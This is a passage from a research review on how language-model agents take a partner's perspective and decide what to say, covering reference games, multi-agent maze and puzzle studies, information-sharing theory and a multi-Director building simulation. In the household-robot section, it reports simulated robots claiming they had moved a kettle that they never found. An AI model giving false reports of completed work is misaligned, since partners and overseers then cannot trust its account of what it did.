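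Several of the same researchers later found the opposite. *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used 160 new scenes and collected five replies to each. When not asked about the speaker's view, five of six GPT models chose the hidden block in at most 7% of replies. When asked, all six chose it more often, by 12 to 88 percentage points, even though they mostly answered the question correctly. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the study, was tested only with the question and chose the hidden block in 2 of 800 replies.

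The added question seems to have changed how the models interpreted the request. Qwen3.8-27B, which shows its reasoning, relied on which block was largest in its own view in 12% of cases without the question and 39% with it. In 318 of the 334 cases where it chose the hidden block after the question, it had treated that block as invisible to the speaker in its reasoning. After a question about the speaker's view, the model may have taken the prompt's "Which number will you move?" to be about its own view. When Guo and colleagues instead asked which block the speaker wanted moved, the six GPT models chose the hidden block 12 to 76 percentage points less often.

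The most effective change was to state that the speaker did not know about the hidden block and could only be referring to visible ones. After that, fewer than 1% of replies described the speaker's view correctly but still chose the hidden block. The six GPT models chose the correct block between 53% and 96% of the time. When they were wrong, they mostly chose the visible block with the highest number painted on it.

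Guo and colleagues cannot say why the question helped in one study and hurt in the other, since the scenes, labels and wording all differed. Their result weakens the claim that a correct report followed by a wrong action proves that a model cannot use someone else's view. But it is not reassuring about instructions, because a dependable partner would not change most of its choices because someone first asked a harmless question.

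Models can also misjudge what two other people share. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) had models follow conversations between people whose maps differed, and some models overestimated the common ground. The error is like assuming that two Directors have agreed on a corner block because it appears in both their pictures.

### What models write for a listener

In the picture and map tests, the models only had to interpret what people said. Jian and Siddharth (2024), in *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?*, tested a model as the speaker and compared its preferences with those of the RSA speaker. They built 2,940 reference games from written descriptions of furniture. Each game had seven pieces that varied in size, colour, type and orientation, and Llama 3 8B had to describe one of them in as few words as possible.

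Besides looking at the model's final answer, the researchers calculated the probability it gave to each of many possible descriptions, 386,510 in total, and compared these probabilities with RSA's scores. Their RSA speaker scored each description by dividing the listener's chance of success by the description's length, so doubling the number of words lowered the score as much as halving the chance of success.

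The best match had a rank correlation of 0.74 but an ordinary correlation of only 0.30. The rank correlation is less impressive than it looks, because half of the comparison was easy. The model could separate descriptions it had generated from ones the researchers had assembled by rule. Among its own descriptions, the rank correlations ranged only from about −0.25 to 0.50. The model also tended to prefer descriptions that listed every feature to shorter ones that would have been enough. These results come from one small model from 2024, but later work found the same preference for detail in larger systems.

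Ma, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Are Not Pragmatically Competent in Referring Expression Generation*, collected people's written and spoken descriptions for about 1,500 images and compared them with descriptions by vision-language models. The models included excessive or irrelevant information and failed to single out the right object. One description can easily have both faults. If the target is the smaller of two red blocks, "the smooth, bright red wooden block with sharp corners" is long but fits both. A speaker has to compare the target with the other objects to know that "small" is the one useful word.

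*Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) reports a similar failure. Before special training, a vision-language model used an average of 15.4 words per description, and human listeners found the right object 75.2% of the time. Training with listeners whose gaze the system estimated cut the average to 4.0 words and raised success to 80.0%, so listeners did not need most of the original words.

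The speaker and listener in these games see much the same thing. *Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication* (2024) comes closer to partial observability by placing the speaker and listener at different points in a scene. It includes 1,485 generated scenes and 2,970 descriptions written by people. Human pairs succeeded 87.6% of the time, and every model tested did much worse, both at describing objects and at interpreting descriptions. The models included GPT-4o, which is now old.

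The models failed in both roles, which suggests that part of the problem was spatial. A model that cannot work out what is on the left from the other side of a room will write bad directions even if it takes the listener's position into account. The test also changes the scene whenever it changes the two positions, so it cannot show whether a model would describe the same object differently for a listener with a different view.

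### The same models as listeners and speakers

If a model can recognise a good message, its bad ones are less likely to come from ignorance. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, tested 14 models on the same material, both as listeners judging whether a piece of language was appropriate and as speakers who had to produce it.

One task used questions with a false assumption, such as how old the current king of France is. A model acting as the speaker should point out that there is no king, and a model acting as the listener should recognize whether someone else's answer does so. In a set of invented scenarios, Mistral 7B rejected the false assumption in only 2% of its own answers but correctly classified 33% of the answers it judged. GPT-4o did about equally well in both roles on these scenarios, but on a harder set of false claims it got 63% right as a listener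 and 38% as a speaker.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the speakers because the judging prompt stated the false assumption, whereas a speaker first had to notice it. The judges also chose among three labels, so random guessing would match Mistral's 33%. Mistral's apparent advantage as a listener may just reflect how rarely it challenged a question.

In a second task, which gives a cleaner comparison, models read a short story in German and either chose between two words, such as "the" and "a", or judged whether a finished sentence was appropriate.

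| Model | Correct when judging | Correct when choosing the word |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 98% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 100% |

Most of the weaker models were better at judging than at writing, while the two newest were better at writing. On a third task, which tested logical deduction, GPT-5 scored 100% in both roles. Several other models failed to use the required answer format so often that their scores mean little.

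In the word task, many models did well when the story called for "a" and badly when it called for "the", even though they recognised a wrong "a" in a finished sentence. Sieker and Zarrieß suggest that the gap appears when the right word conflicts with what a model would normally write. This fits the account of bounded pragmatic speakers, in which a strong habit in the base speaker can outweigh a listener model that works properly.

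The advantage for listeners does not extend to every task. Junker, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners*, found that models had trouble interpreting descriptions of colour patches and colour grids, which people find straightforward. Tan, Prystawski and colleagues (2025), in *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models*, used games in which players repeatedly refer to the same unfamiliar figures. Without relevant earlier turns, the models did better than chance but much worse than people. So a model that writes poor descriptions may also be unreliable at picking the best one from a list.

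### Two robots with different records of a house

In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026) studied longer exchanges, which give a speaker a chance to learn about its partner that a single message does not. The speakers were two simulated household robots, one four-legged and one humanoid, controlled by separate copies of a language model. They started in different rooms, and each kept a private record of the rooms, furniture and objects it had seen. Only the humanoid could perform actions such as cleaning objects or turning them on.

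The researchers compared silent pairs with pairs that could send messages. In one version, sending a message took up a turn that the robot could have used to act, and in the other it did not. The table shows results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a set of 80 tasks.

| Messages | Tasks completed | Decisions where both chose the same action on the same target | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6% | 94.1% | 0 |
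| Cost a turn, sparing use | 52.9% | 1.5% | 3.8 |
| Cost a turn, frequent use encouraged | 47.1% | 0% | 4.2 |
| Free, sparing use | 41.2% | 22.4% | 13.4 |
| Free, frequent use encouraged | 39.2% | 1.4% | 19.2 |

Talking nearly eliminated duplicated effort between the robots, but they completed fewer tasks than silent pairs. When messages carried a penalty, success also fell by 37 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and by 5 for Mistral Large. Two robots that go after the same object waste time, but one may still succeed if the other fails, which could be why the silent pairs did so well.

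To find out what went wrong, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür checked which robots had seen each object named in a message. When sending a message used up a turn, the robots mentioned objects 511 times. Only 59 of these mentions (12%) were of objects the sender had seen and the receiver had not, while 110 were of objects both had seen and 337 (66%) were of objects neither had seen. The share neither had seen was almost the same when messages did not use up a turn.

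Another score measured whether senders mentioned objects their partner had not seen. Suppose a sender has seen ten objects and its partner has not seen four of them. If 40% of the objects the sender mentions are new to the partner, it does no better than choosing at random from what it has seen, and it scores zero. The senders did worse than random, scoring −0.085 when sending a message used up a turn and −0.232 when it did not.

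The first of these figures is probably too harsh, because the formula counts every mention of an object that nobody has seen against the sender. Without those mentions, 59 of the 169 mentions of things the sender had seen (35%) were new to the receiver, compared with 25% for free messages. The robots seem to have chosen their content somewhat better when messages were not free. With free messages, they kept repeating nearly identical status updates.

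A similar problem affects the measure of whether dialogue brought the two robots' records closer together. The measure adds the objects each robot has heard about to its record, then calculates the share of all recorded objects that appear in both records. With costly messages, adding these objects lowered the overlap from 0.67 to 0.51. Without the unseen objects, it would have risen by 0.19. The measure adds an unseen object only to the receiver's record, so if one robot suggests looking for the lamp named in their shared instructions, the measured overlap falls even though both robots have read about the lamp.

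Talking about objects they had not seen sometimes caused the robots to fail. In one task they had to gather a kettle, a lamp and a backpack. The first robot immediately announced that it had moved the kettle. Its partner reported that it could not find a kettle, but soon afterwards confirmed that this part was finished. When the first robot then admitted that it didn't know where the kettle was, the partner wrongly corrected it. They gave up on the lamp and the backpack, and finally claimed to have put the kettle on a chair. The pair completed none of the task, whereas silent robots had completed 83% of it.

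Messages could also help a great deal. In another task, the first robot said exactly where it had put a toy pineapple and what the humanoid should place next to it. The pair finished the whole task, whereas the silent pair had finished a third of it. The two conversations differed mostly in whether the messages were true. Even a robot with a perfect model of its listener would cause problems if it reported work it had not done. All three language models date from 2024, and newer ones may make fewer false reports.

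### Giving the right fact to the right partner

Sometimes a speaker has to keep a fact from one partner while giving it to another. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 160 simulated workplace conversations among three to five agents, who can post to the whole group or message each other privately. In one conversation, a manager, a human resources officer and a finance officer plan layoffs. The human resources officer must help without revealing that a particular employee is on protected leave.

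A judge model scored how well the agents shared permitted facts, whether they asked the right colleague for missing ones, how quickly they learned what they needed, and how often they leaked secrets. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and failure on any one measure lowers the combined score. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the judge's decisions and agreed with about 95% of them.

GPT-5 had the best overall score, 0.62, when a separate call to the same model analysed the other agents before each turn. With an ordinary prompt, it scored 0.53 overall, with 0.75 for sharing but only 0.22 for asking. No model scored above 0.32 for asking with any of the four main prompting methods. In 80% of the failed cases, the agent never asked. In the rest, it chose the wrong person or the wrong channel.

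The set-up partly explains the difference between sharing and asking. Each agent's prompt listed the facts it could share and the ones it had to protect, so an agent could score well on sharing by following the list. To ask a good question, it had to work out for itself what it was missing. The sharing scores therefore probably overstate how well these models would identify a partner's needs without such a list.

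The most informative experiment compared two versions of GPT-4o that kept different notes. One kept a running record of what each colleague knew, lacked and wanted. The other kept a record of the same size and structure but used it to plan its own actions. If only the organisation of the notes mattered, the two versions should have performed equally well.

| GPT-4o's notes | Sharing | Asking | Speed | Leaks | Overall |
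|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About its own plans | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 7.1% | 0.33 |
| About its colleagues | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 2.7% | 0.40 |

Notes about colleagues improved sharing and reduced leaks, but they made the agent slightly worse at asking. This makes sense if a model of the partner mainly helps the agent decide what to tell them, while asking depends on noticing gaps in its own knowledge. These results are also some of the clearest evidence that a written listener model can change what a language model says. The benefit was smaller for the stronger model, however. In YS and colleagues' tests, the notes raised GPT-4o's overall score from 0.15 with the ordinary prompt to 0.40, but GPT-5's only from 0.53 to 0.61.

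### Competing explanations of the failures

Current models seem to have some information about what a partner can see. Most of the models that Guo and colleagues tested could report the speaker's view, and GPT-6 Astra almost never chose the hidden block. The idea that models fail to use this information fits more of the evidence than the idea that they lack it. Llama 3 played poorly even when the partner's next move was available to it, and Qwen often noted in its reasoning that the speaker could not see a block, then chose it anyway. GPT-4o leaked fewer secrets once it had to write down what its colleagues knew.

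A model's written reasoning may not be the process that produced its answer, so it is imperfect evidence of what happens inside the model. A more direct method is to train a simple classifier to predict what the partner sees from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers can then alter those activations and check whether the message changes. If the classifier succeeds but altering the activations does not change the message, the model represents the partner's view without using it.

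Weak spatial reasoning is a plausible cause of failure when two agents look at a scene from different places. The models in Zhang and colleagues' study also misreported what the speaker could see in more than a quarter of cases. But spatial reasoning can't explain the extra words in the furniture games or the missing questions in the workplace conversations, because both used only text.

The surplus words look more like a habit of thoroughness. A chatbot usually writes for an unknown reader, and a full description is sensible when the writer does not know what the reader can see. People who rate answers may reward thoroughness for the same reason. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür give a related explanation for their robots, whose language models had learned from ordinary text conversations in which sending a message carried no penalty and physical objects rarely came up. The drop from 15.4 words to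 4.0 after training shows that these models can learn to write shorter descriptions. Thoroughness does not fully explain the surplus words, though, because a thorough speaker would at least include the detail that identifies the object.

Running a version of Hawkins and colleagues' curtain experiment on language models could help separate these explanations. A model that is thorough by habit would write a long description with or without the curtains. A model that represents the listener but does not use that representation would also write the same message both times, but it should begin to adjust the message if the prompt includes a reminder to consider what the listener sees. If the trouble is spatial, a plain statement of what the listener can see should help more than a reminder.

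## Deciding which private facts to send and when to ask

A speaker who knows exactly what the listener can see still has to decide what to tell them. A full account may be too long to send or for the listener to use. If the speaker sends a short summary instead, it may leave out the fact the listener needs, and sometimes the speaker can't tell which fact that is until the listener asks.

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, break the problem into three requirements:

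- Sufficiency. The format of the messages has to preserve the information that the decision depends on.
- Selection. The sender has to pick out the relevant facts and actually send them.
- Use. The recipient has to draw the right conclusion from what arrives.

A team's wrong answer isn't enough to tell which requirement the team failed. To tell the failures apart, Chu and Shen built small tasks for which they could calculate the best possible answer, then checked which facts had reached the agent that made the final decision. Most of their agents ran on two fairly small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B.

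### When a probability can stand in for the facts

One agent knows which of two types of connector a customer ordered, and another knows which type the warehouse delivered. Both types are equally likely, and the delivery is independent of the order. The agents want to know whether the delivery matches the order, and they can find out by telling each other the types.

Suppose the two agents exchange only their estimates of the probability of a match. The agent that sees an order for type A knows that half of all deliveries are type A, so it reports 50%. It would also report 50% if the order were for type B. The other agent is in the same position, so neither learns anything from the other's report, even though both reports are accurate.

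Chu and Shen measure the damage with information theory. Write Y for the answer, U for the private evidence of all the agents, S for what they all know already and P for their probability reports. The entropy H measures uncertainty. It is zero when the answer is certain, and for a yes-or-no question it is highest when the chances are even. The reporting loss is:

Δ = H(Y | S, P) − H(Y | S, U) = I(Y; U | S, P)

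H(Y | S, P) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains after hearing the reports, and H(Y | S, U) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing all the evidence. The difference is the conditional mutual information I(Y; U | S, P), which is how much someone who already had the reports would still learn about the answer from the evidence.

In the connector case, the reports leave both outcomes equally likely, so H(Y | S, P) = −(½ log ½ + ½ log ½) = log 2. The connector types leave no uncertainty, so H(Y | S, U) = 0 and the loss is log 2, or one bit.

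Probability reports can also lose nothing. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, three agents each read a private sensor that is right 70% of the time about whether a machine is faulty. All three also see the result of a shared inspection. The sensors make their errors independently, so each report captures everything that matters about the reading behind it. The one complication is that every agent has already counted the inspection. For n agents, the correct way to combine their odds is:

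joint odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ) / (shared odds)ⁿ⁻¹

Suppose half of all machines are faulty, and an inspection that is right 75% of the time indicates a fault. The shared odds of a fault are then 3 to 1. Each agent also has a private sensor that is right 70% of the time. An agent whose sensor indicates a fault has odds of 3 × 0.7/0.3, or 7, and one whose sensor indicates no fault has odds of 3 × 0.3/0.7, or about 1.29. If two sensors indicate a fault and one does not, the three agents' odds multiply to 63. Dividing by 3² removes the two extra counts of the inspection and gives odds of 7, a probability of 87.5%, which is what someone with all four readings would calculate. Without the division, the probability would be about 98%.

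When software combined the Qwen models' reports this way, the result was exact for all 32 possible patterns of readings. The same method got only 44 of 60 cases right on a version of the connector task that added requirements for capacity and temperature. When software instead passed the specifications themselves to a model, the model got all 60 right. Both Qwen models had reported their own probabilities correctly, so the errors came from the format.

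The 44 correct answers out of 60 (73%) are less impressive than they sound, because always answering "no" would be right for 72% of the 64 possible combinations. The connectors match in half of the combinations, and capacity and temperature each meet the requirement in three quarters, so only 18 of the 64 are compatible.

Chu and Shen also built nine settings in which the reporting loss ranged from zero to log 2. For the larger Qwen model, the measured penalty for exchanging probabilities was always within 0.02 of the calculated loss. The smaller model's results were further from the theory because it made mistakes both in its reports and in reading the full evidence.

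Agents can also exchange only the actions they favour, which usually reveals less. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, prove this for a game with hidden values that are each +1 or −1. In a small version, Alice knows b₁ and b₃, Bob knows b₂, and they have to choose between "yes" and "no". The probability that "yes" is correct is:

0.5 + 0.20 b₁ + 0.15 b₁b₂ + 0.10 b₁b₂b₃

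Suppose b₁ and b₃ are +1 and b₂ is −1. The probability is 0.45, so "no" is the better choice. Alice speaks first. The terms containing b₂ average out to zero for her, so she reports 0.70. Bob infers from this that b₁ is +1 and replies with 0.55. Alice then infers that b₂ is −1 and arrives at 0.45.

If they exchange only actions, Alice proposes "yes". Bob's probability is 0.55, so he agrees. He would also have agreed if b₂ were +1, when his probability would be 0.85, so Alice learns nothing about b₂ and they settle on "yes". Exchanging actions leads to the worse choice in a quarter of such games.

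Sending probabilities works in this game because each number Alice or Bob might report corresponds to only one set of relevant facts. In the connector case, however, every set of facts produces the same number. So a sender can replace the facts with a probability only if the recipient can work out from it whatever the decision still depends on.

The reported numbers also have to be accurate. Shi and colleagues had pairs of language models solve mazes by exchanging either a proposed next move or a probability for each direction. For three of the four models, probabilities worked no better than moves. The researchers then trained a small program on 100 mazes to correct the stated probabilities, so that moves rated at 70%, for example, were right about 70% of the time. After four rounds of messages, the corrected probabilities at least doubled every model's success rate.

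Some of that gain had little to do with communication, because the goal was always in the bottom right corner and the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. The researchers tried a crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left with equal odds of down and right. This rule worked about as well as the trained correction for GPT-5.4-nano and slightly worse for GPT-5.

### Asking before telling

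Sometimes the sender has the right facts and a suitable format but doesn't know which fact the recipient needs. In Chu and Shen's lookup task, one agent has a manual that lists K error codes and whether each requires a repair. Another agent knows which code a machine is showing.

If only the agent with the manual can speak, it has to send enough to answer any possible question, which takes roughly one bit for each of the manual's K entries. If the other agent names the code first, the question takes about log₂ K bits and the reply takes one. The total is then 7 bits instead of about 64 for a manual with 64 codes, and 11 bits instead of about 1,024 for one with 1,024 codes. This comparison comes from communication complexity, the study of how many bits separate parties must exchange to compute something together.

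Chu and Shen tested whether models benefit from asking in practice by limiting messages to a total of 64 tokens (words or parts of words). They used 100 manuals, half with 16 entries and half with 64. When the agents asked first, both Qwen models got all 100 answers right. When software sent as many entries as would fit, they got 74 right. Only seven entries fitted, and the one they needed was among them in 29 cases, which means that many of the correct answers were guesses. When everyone knew the code from the start, the models got all 100 right with either method. The advantage of asking therefore came from telling the sender what to send.

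Results were worse when a model chose the entries without knowing the question. Qwen 27B, whose prompt advised it to send at most five entries, sent the right one in 19 cases and got 69 answers right. Every entry was equally likely to matter, so the best policy was to send as many as would fit in the message.

Asking lost its advantage once software encoded the table more compactly. Chu and Shen wrote it in hexadecimal, with each digit covering four entries. A 64-entry manual then took at most 33 tokens, including the error code, compared with 460 in the original format. A single message was enough, and both methods answered all 50 test cases correctly. This is consistent with the theory, since the table still contains about 64 bits. But 64 bits is very little data, and asking had seemed necessary only because the original format used so many tokens.

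A count of delivered tokens also leaves out the extra computation needed to ask. Asking first delivered 28 tokens per case, compared with 61 for sending what fitted, but it took three calls to the model instead of one. Including its reasoning, Qwen 27B processed 12,203 tokens per case when asking first, compared with 4,680 when sending what fitted. The cost term in the speaker's utility should arguably include this computation as well as message length.

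The method also depends on the agent asking. Gemma-4-E4B, a small model from Google, left out the question in 32 of 50 exchanges, nearly always by sending an empty message. It got 35 answers right, slightly fewer than the 37 it got when software sent whatever fitted. It was correct in all 16 cases where both the question and the right entry arrived. The workplace agents that YS and colleagues tested also failed to get information mostly because they never asked for it.

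### Sharing everything at the start

When there are few facts and there is no penalty for sending messages, agents can send everything they know. *AsymPuzl* (Cadet, Koh and Chin, 2025) tests this with a puzzle made of coloured shapes in a row. One agent, Alice, sees only the position of each shape, and the other, Bob, sees only its colour. If both send their full lists, they can solve a puzzle of any size in two turns.

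GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 usually did this, and they solved every puzzle, including those with 20 pieces. Most of the other models exchanged one item at a time. Cadet and colleagues allowed twice as many turns as there were pieces, so this approach could have worked, but it gave the agents more chances to make mistakes. When both agents learned after each turn which of them had finished, GPT-4o solved 80% of puzzles with five pieces and 17% of those with 20. Claude 3.5's success rate fell from 83% to 17%.

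More information did not always help. Without feedback, Claude 3.5 solved 67% of the five-piece puzzles. It solved 87% when each agent learned which of its own positions were wrong, but only 37% when each also learned which of its partner's positions were wrong. Alice could not see Bob's working answer, so she could do little with a list of his mistakes.

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on a harder problem with the same basic structure. Two agents had to find a route through a six-by-six maze. Each had a map with about half of the cells hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move and could write whatever they liked for up to 50 turns. Another model then read the conversation and extracted the route.

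The score was the share of the shortest route that the agents had covered. If the goal was eight steps from the start and they stopped two steps short, they scored 0.75. Most models could at least partly solve the mazes alone, and half were nearly perfect with the full map. Almost all did worse when paired with a copy of themselves, by widely varying amounts.

| Two copies of | Average score | Mazes solved |
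|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.90 | 82% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 23% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.39 | 1% |

The figures for Claude Sonnet 4 are probably too low. Its agents sometimes split up to explore, which the instructions did not clearly forbid but the scoring software could not handle.

The opening messages suggest one reason for the differences. OpenAI's o3 explained its coordinate system, described its map cell by cell, and asked about particular hidden cells near the start. GPT-4.1-mini mentioned only the two cells next to the start and asked what its partner could see there.

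Davidson and colleagues had language models rate about 2,600 conversations on whether the agents had shared their maps, combined them, and agreed on the start and goal. Pairings with higher ratings got further through the maze, with a correlation of 0.69. Conversations in which agents planned more than three moves ahead averaged 0.75, and the rest averaged 0.47. But planning ahead did not help when the agents had not shared any of this information, presumably because they were planning across cells they could not see. Stronger models are more likely to do all of these things, and the researchers could only partly adjust for that.

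The researchers got more convincing evidence by swapping models partway through the task. They had o3 write the opening message and copies of GPT-4.1-mini do the rest. o3 had seen only its own half of the map at that point, so it could not have worked out the full route, but its one message still improved the result substantially. When the weaker model began instead, o3 helped less the later it took over.

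The order also mattered when the two models simply took turns. They scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. In one conversation that GPT-4.1-mini opened, o3 partly imitated its partner's style and never described its whole map. So even for a model that normally shares everything, whether it does so can depend on how the conversation starts.

The prompt may have made the problem worse. It told the agents that the game was timed and that they should hurry, which could discourage a long opening message. Models working alone got the same instruction but had no partner to brief.

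### Conversation on a limited budget

An agent can't send everything when the facts are hard to put into words or the messages have to be short. A conversation should then help, because the agent can use each reply to decide what to say next. Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MT-PingEval* by giving two players 128 tokens each and varying the number of turns. With two turns, one player sends a single long message and the other has to answer. With 16 turns, each player can send eight messages of up to 16 tokens.

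The players could split any long message over several turns, so in principle extra turns never make a game harder, but whether they make it easier depends on the game. Eisenstein and colleagues classify games by the number of messages needed before someone can answer. The connector example needs one message, since one agent can name its connector's type and the other can compare. Looking up an entry in a large table needs two, a question and a reply.

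The researchers tested five models on 1,000 examples of each of five games and found that extra turns of conversation rarely helped. One game involved questions about two pictures, and each player could see only one of them. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned before replying, its accuracy fell from 61.5% with two turns to 58.8% with 16. Without reasoning, its accuracy rose from 53.2% to 59.3%, so conversation and private reasoning may partly substitute for each other.

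In two games, one player described a picture and the other had to find it among several. Every model did worse when allowed more turns, mainly because the players stopped too early. With photographs and a limit of 16 turns, Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four on average. Each turn allowed 16 tokens, so the two players together sent at most about 64 of their 256 tokens on average. The prompt had told the guesser that asking for clarification was better than guessing wrong.

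Models did better with more turns in a game where two players each had a list of people and had to find the one person on both lists. But the models mostly named one person per turn until they happened to name the right one. With 16 turns, a program that named people at random beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning.

Eisenstein and colleagues describe one game in which Gemini 2.5 Flash needed seven messages to reach the right person, Isabella. Hers was the only first name on both Alice's and Bob's lists, so if Alice had sent her nine names at the start, Bob could have answered immediately.

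Chess produced a better example of selection. Each player saw a different position from the same game, and they had to work out which came earlier. A whole board is hard to describe in a few words, but the players only needed to compare the number of pieces on their boards. Captures reduce that number and no move increases it, since promotion only replaces a pawn, so the position with more pieces is earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro often compared piece counts, and with reasoning it was right 91.4% of the time in games of up to eight turns. The other models did not find this strategy. Several listed what seemed to be random pieces and scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

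People who played a similar photograph game chose correctly 86% to 91% of the time, better than any of the models. They used about 60 words per picture between them, over an average of 5.5 turns. Most model players used fewer than 50 tokens each, so the people did not succeed by saying much more. The comparison is rough because the people spoke aloud, had no word limit and chose from more pictures. Still, half of their turns were five words or shorter, which suggests that short turns alone do not make the task hard.

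Eisenstein and colleagues saw similar trends in newer Gemini models. When they gave Gemini 3.5 Flash more tokens along with more turns, it played chess better but did not consistently improve in the picture games.

### Facts that only one member knows

Choosing which facts to send is harder in a group, where everyone knows some facts and only one member knows others. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus found in 1985 that groups spend more time discussing the facts their members share, which can lead to a bad decision. Suppose three people are choosing between two suppliers. All three know that the first is cheaper, and each knows of a serious defect in its products that the others don't know about. If they discuss only the price, they will choose the wrong supplier.

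Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) turned this type of problem into 65 tasks for language models in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. Chu and Shen report that, across 15 models, overall accuracy was 30.1% for groups and 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. Li and colleagues report that the agents could combine facts once someone had mentioned them, but often failed to mention facts that only they knew.

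A speaker with a good model of its listener should usually favor facts that only the speaker has, because repeating a fact that everyone knows changes nobody's beliefs. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's household robots made a similar mistake when they kept sending each other nearly identical status updates.

### When the facts arrive but do not help

Sending all the facts does not guarantee that the recipient will use them correctly. Chu and Shen tested this with a manual of 1,024 entries, which fits into about 240 tokens as hexadecimal digits. Qwen 27B received the complete table and the error code every time but answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly. When the researchers reran the same prompts with its reasoning limit raised from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, it got all 25 right. The original message had contained enough information, but the model needed more reasoning tokens to find the right digit.

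Asking first also got 25 of 25, even with the lower limit, because the reader received one entry instead of a thousand. But it used about eight times as many tokens in total as the run that got 22. A developer who cares mainly about computing costs might reasonably prefer to send the full table.

In the maze study, Davidson and colleagues also tested each model alone, giving it both incomplete maps so that it had all the information and no partner to misunderstand. About a third of the models still did significantly worse than with one complete map. For these models, some of the trouble in pairs probably comes from combining the two maps rather than from exchanging messages.

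Other failures came from how the recipient interpreted a message. In one conversation between two copies of Grok-3, an agent listed its cells as row and column without saying so, and its partner read them as column and row. The start (1,1) and goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so they didn't reveal the mismatch. The partner then reported a wall at (1,2), and the first agent accepted this even though its own map showed an open cell there. The first agent had also misreported some cells. Stating the order of the coordinates would have helped more than listing most of the cells.

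A full list at the start can also help the agents catch mistakes later. In another maze, Gemini 2.5 Flash objected to a move because it misidentified the cell as a wall. Grok-3-mini pointed out that Gemini's earlier message had shown the cell as open. Gemini rechecked its map and acknowledged the error.

In Cadet and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 3.2 tended to ignore their partner's messages and solved none of the puzzles. Eisenstein and colleagues found little sign in chess that players agreed too readily. When one player suggested an answer early and the other accepted it, the answer was right 90% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 95% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, each higher than that model's overall accuracy.

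Shi and colleagues found that longer messages could be worse than short ones. In some of their maze tests, each agent received its partner's full response instead of just probabilities. Both models almost always failed, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of the mazes when it had the whole map. GPT-4.1-mini wrote its responses mostly to choose a move, so they may not have included the cells its partner needed. GPT-5.4-nano failed even though it was explicitly told to write something for its partner. These results are hard to reconcile with GPT-5's near-perfect score in the original maze study unless the message's content and the reader's ability matter much more than length.

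In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to find where such conversations break down. They gave 11 models 32 kinds of puzzle that a single agent with all the information could usually solve, then split the information between two agents. In failed conversations, the agents were more likely to make claims that neither agent's information supported. They were also less likely to ask each other specific questions, combine their information before deciding, or recalculate the answer before accepting it.

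The researchers then added an instruction for each of these four steps to the prompt. This recovered about 38% of the performance that the models had lost by working in pairs. Without the instruction to ask questions, the prompt recovered only 18%, and without the instruction to recalculate, 10%. Removing the instruction to combine information made almost no difference. The margins of error are wide, so the exact ranking of the instructions is uncertain. But the instructions gave the models no new facts about the puzzles, so at least some of the loss came from the models not taking steps they were able to take.

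## Several speakers instructing one builder

When several people instruct the same listener, each has to consider the other speakers as well as the listener. A new instruction may repeat what someone has just said, contradict it or supply a missing detail. Nath and colleagues built CRAFT, a text-only simulation of the Lego task, to test whether language models can handle this.

### Three walls and nine stacks

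As in the human version, the target has nine stacks of up to three layers each. Blocks come in five colours and two sizes. A small block fills one space, and a large block fills two neighbouring spaces on the same layer. The table shows the grid from above and which Directors can see each stack.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far row | Left and far Directors | Far Director | Far and right Directors |
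| Middle row | Left Director | Nobody | Right Director |
| Near row | Left Director | Nobody | Right Director |

Nath and colleagues write in one passage that the far Director can see into the interior, but in the Builder's prompt they write that nobody can. The table follows their list of the cells in each view, which agrees with the prompt. In this layout, the far Director's view shares one corner with each of the other two views, and the left and right Directors' views don't overlap.

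The seven visible stacks are always three layers high, and the two hidden ones have between zero and two layers, so a target has 21 to 25 filled spaces. The researchers call the filled spaces "blocks", apparently counting each large block twice. The 20 test structures average 23.2 filled spaces, so no Director can see roughly 9% of a typical target.

The views also distort size. In one test structure, a large orange block lies along the bottom of the far wall, from the left corner to the middle. The far Director sees both halves, so the block looks large, but the left Director sees only the end in the corner, so it looks small from there. The same happens to every large block that touches a shared corner, because it must run along one wall or the other.

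The Directors' prompt makes this worse by stating that a block marked as size one is a small block. A left Director who reads the view correctly and believes the prompt will wrongly ask for a small orange block. To avoid this, the Director has to realise that the block might continue along a wall that only someone else can see.

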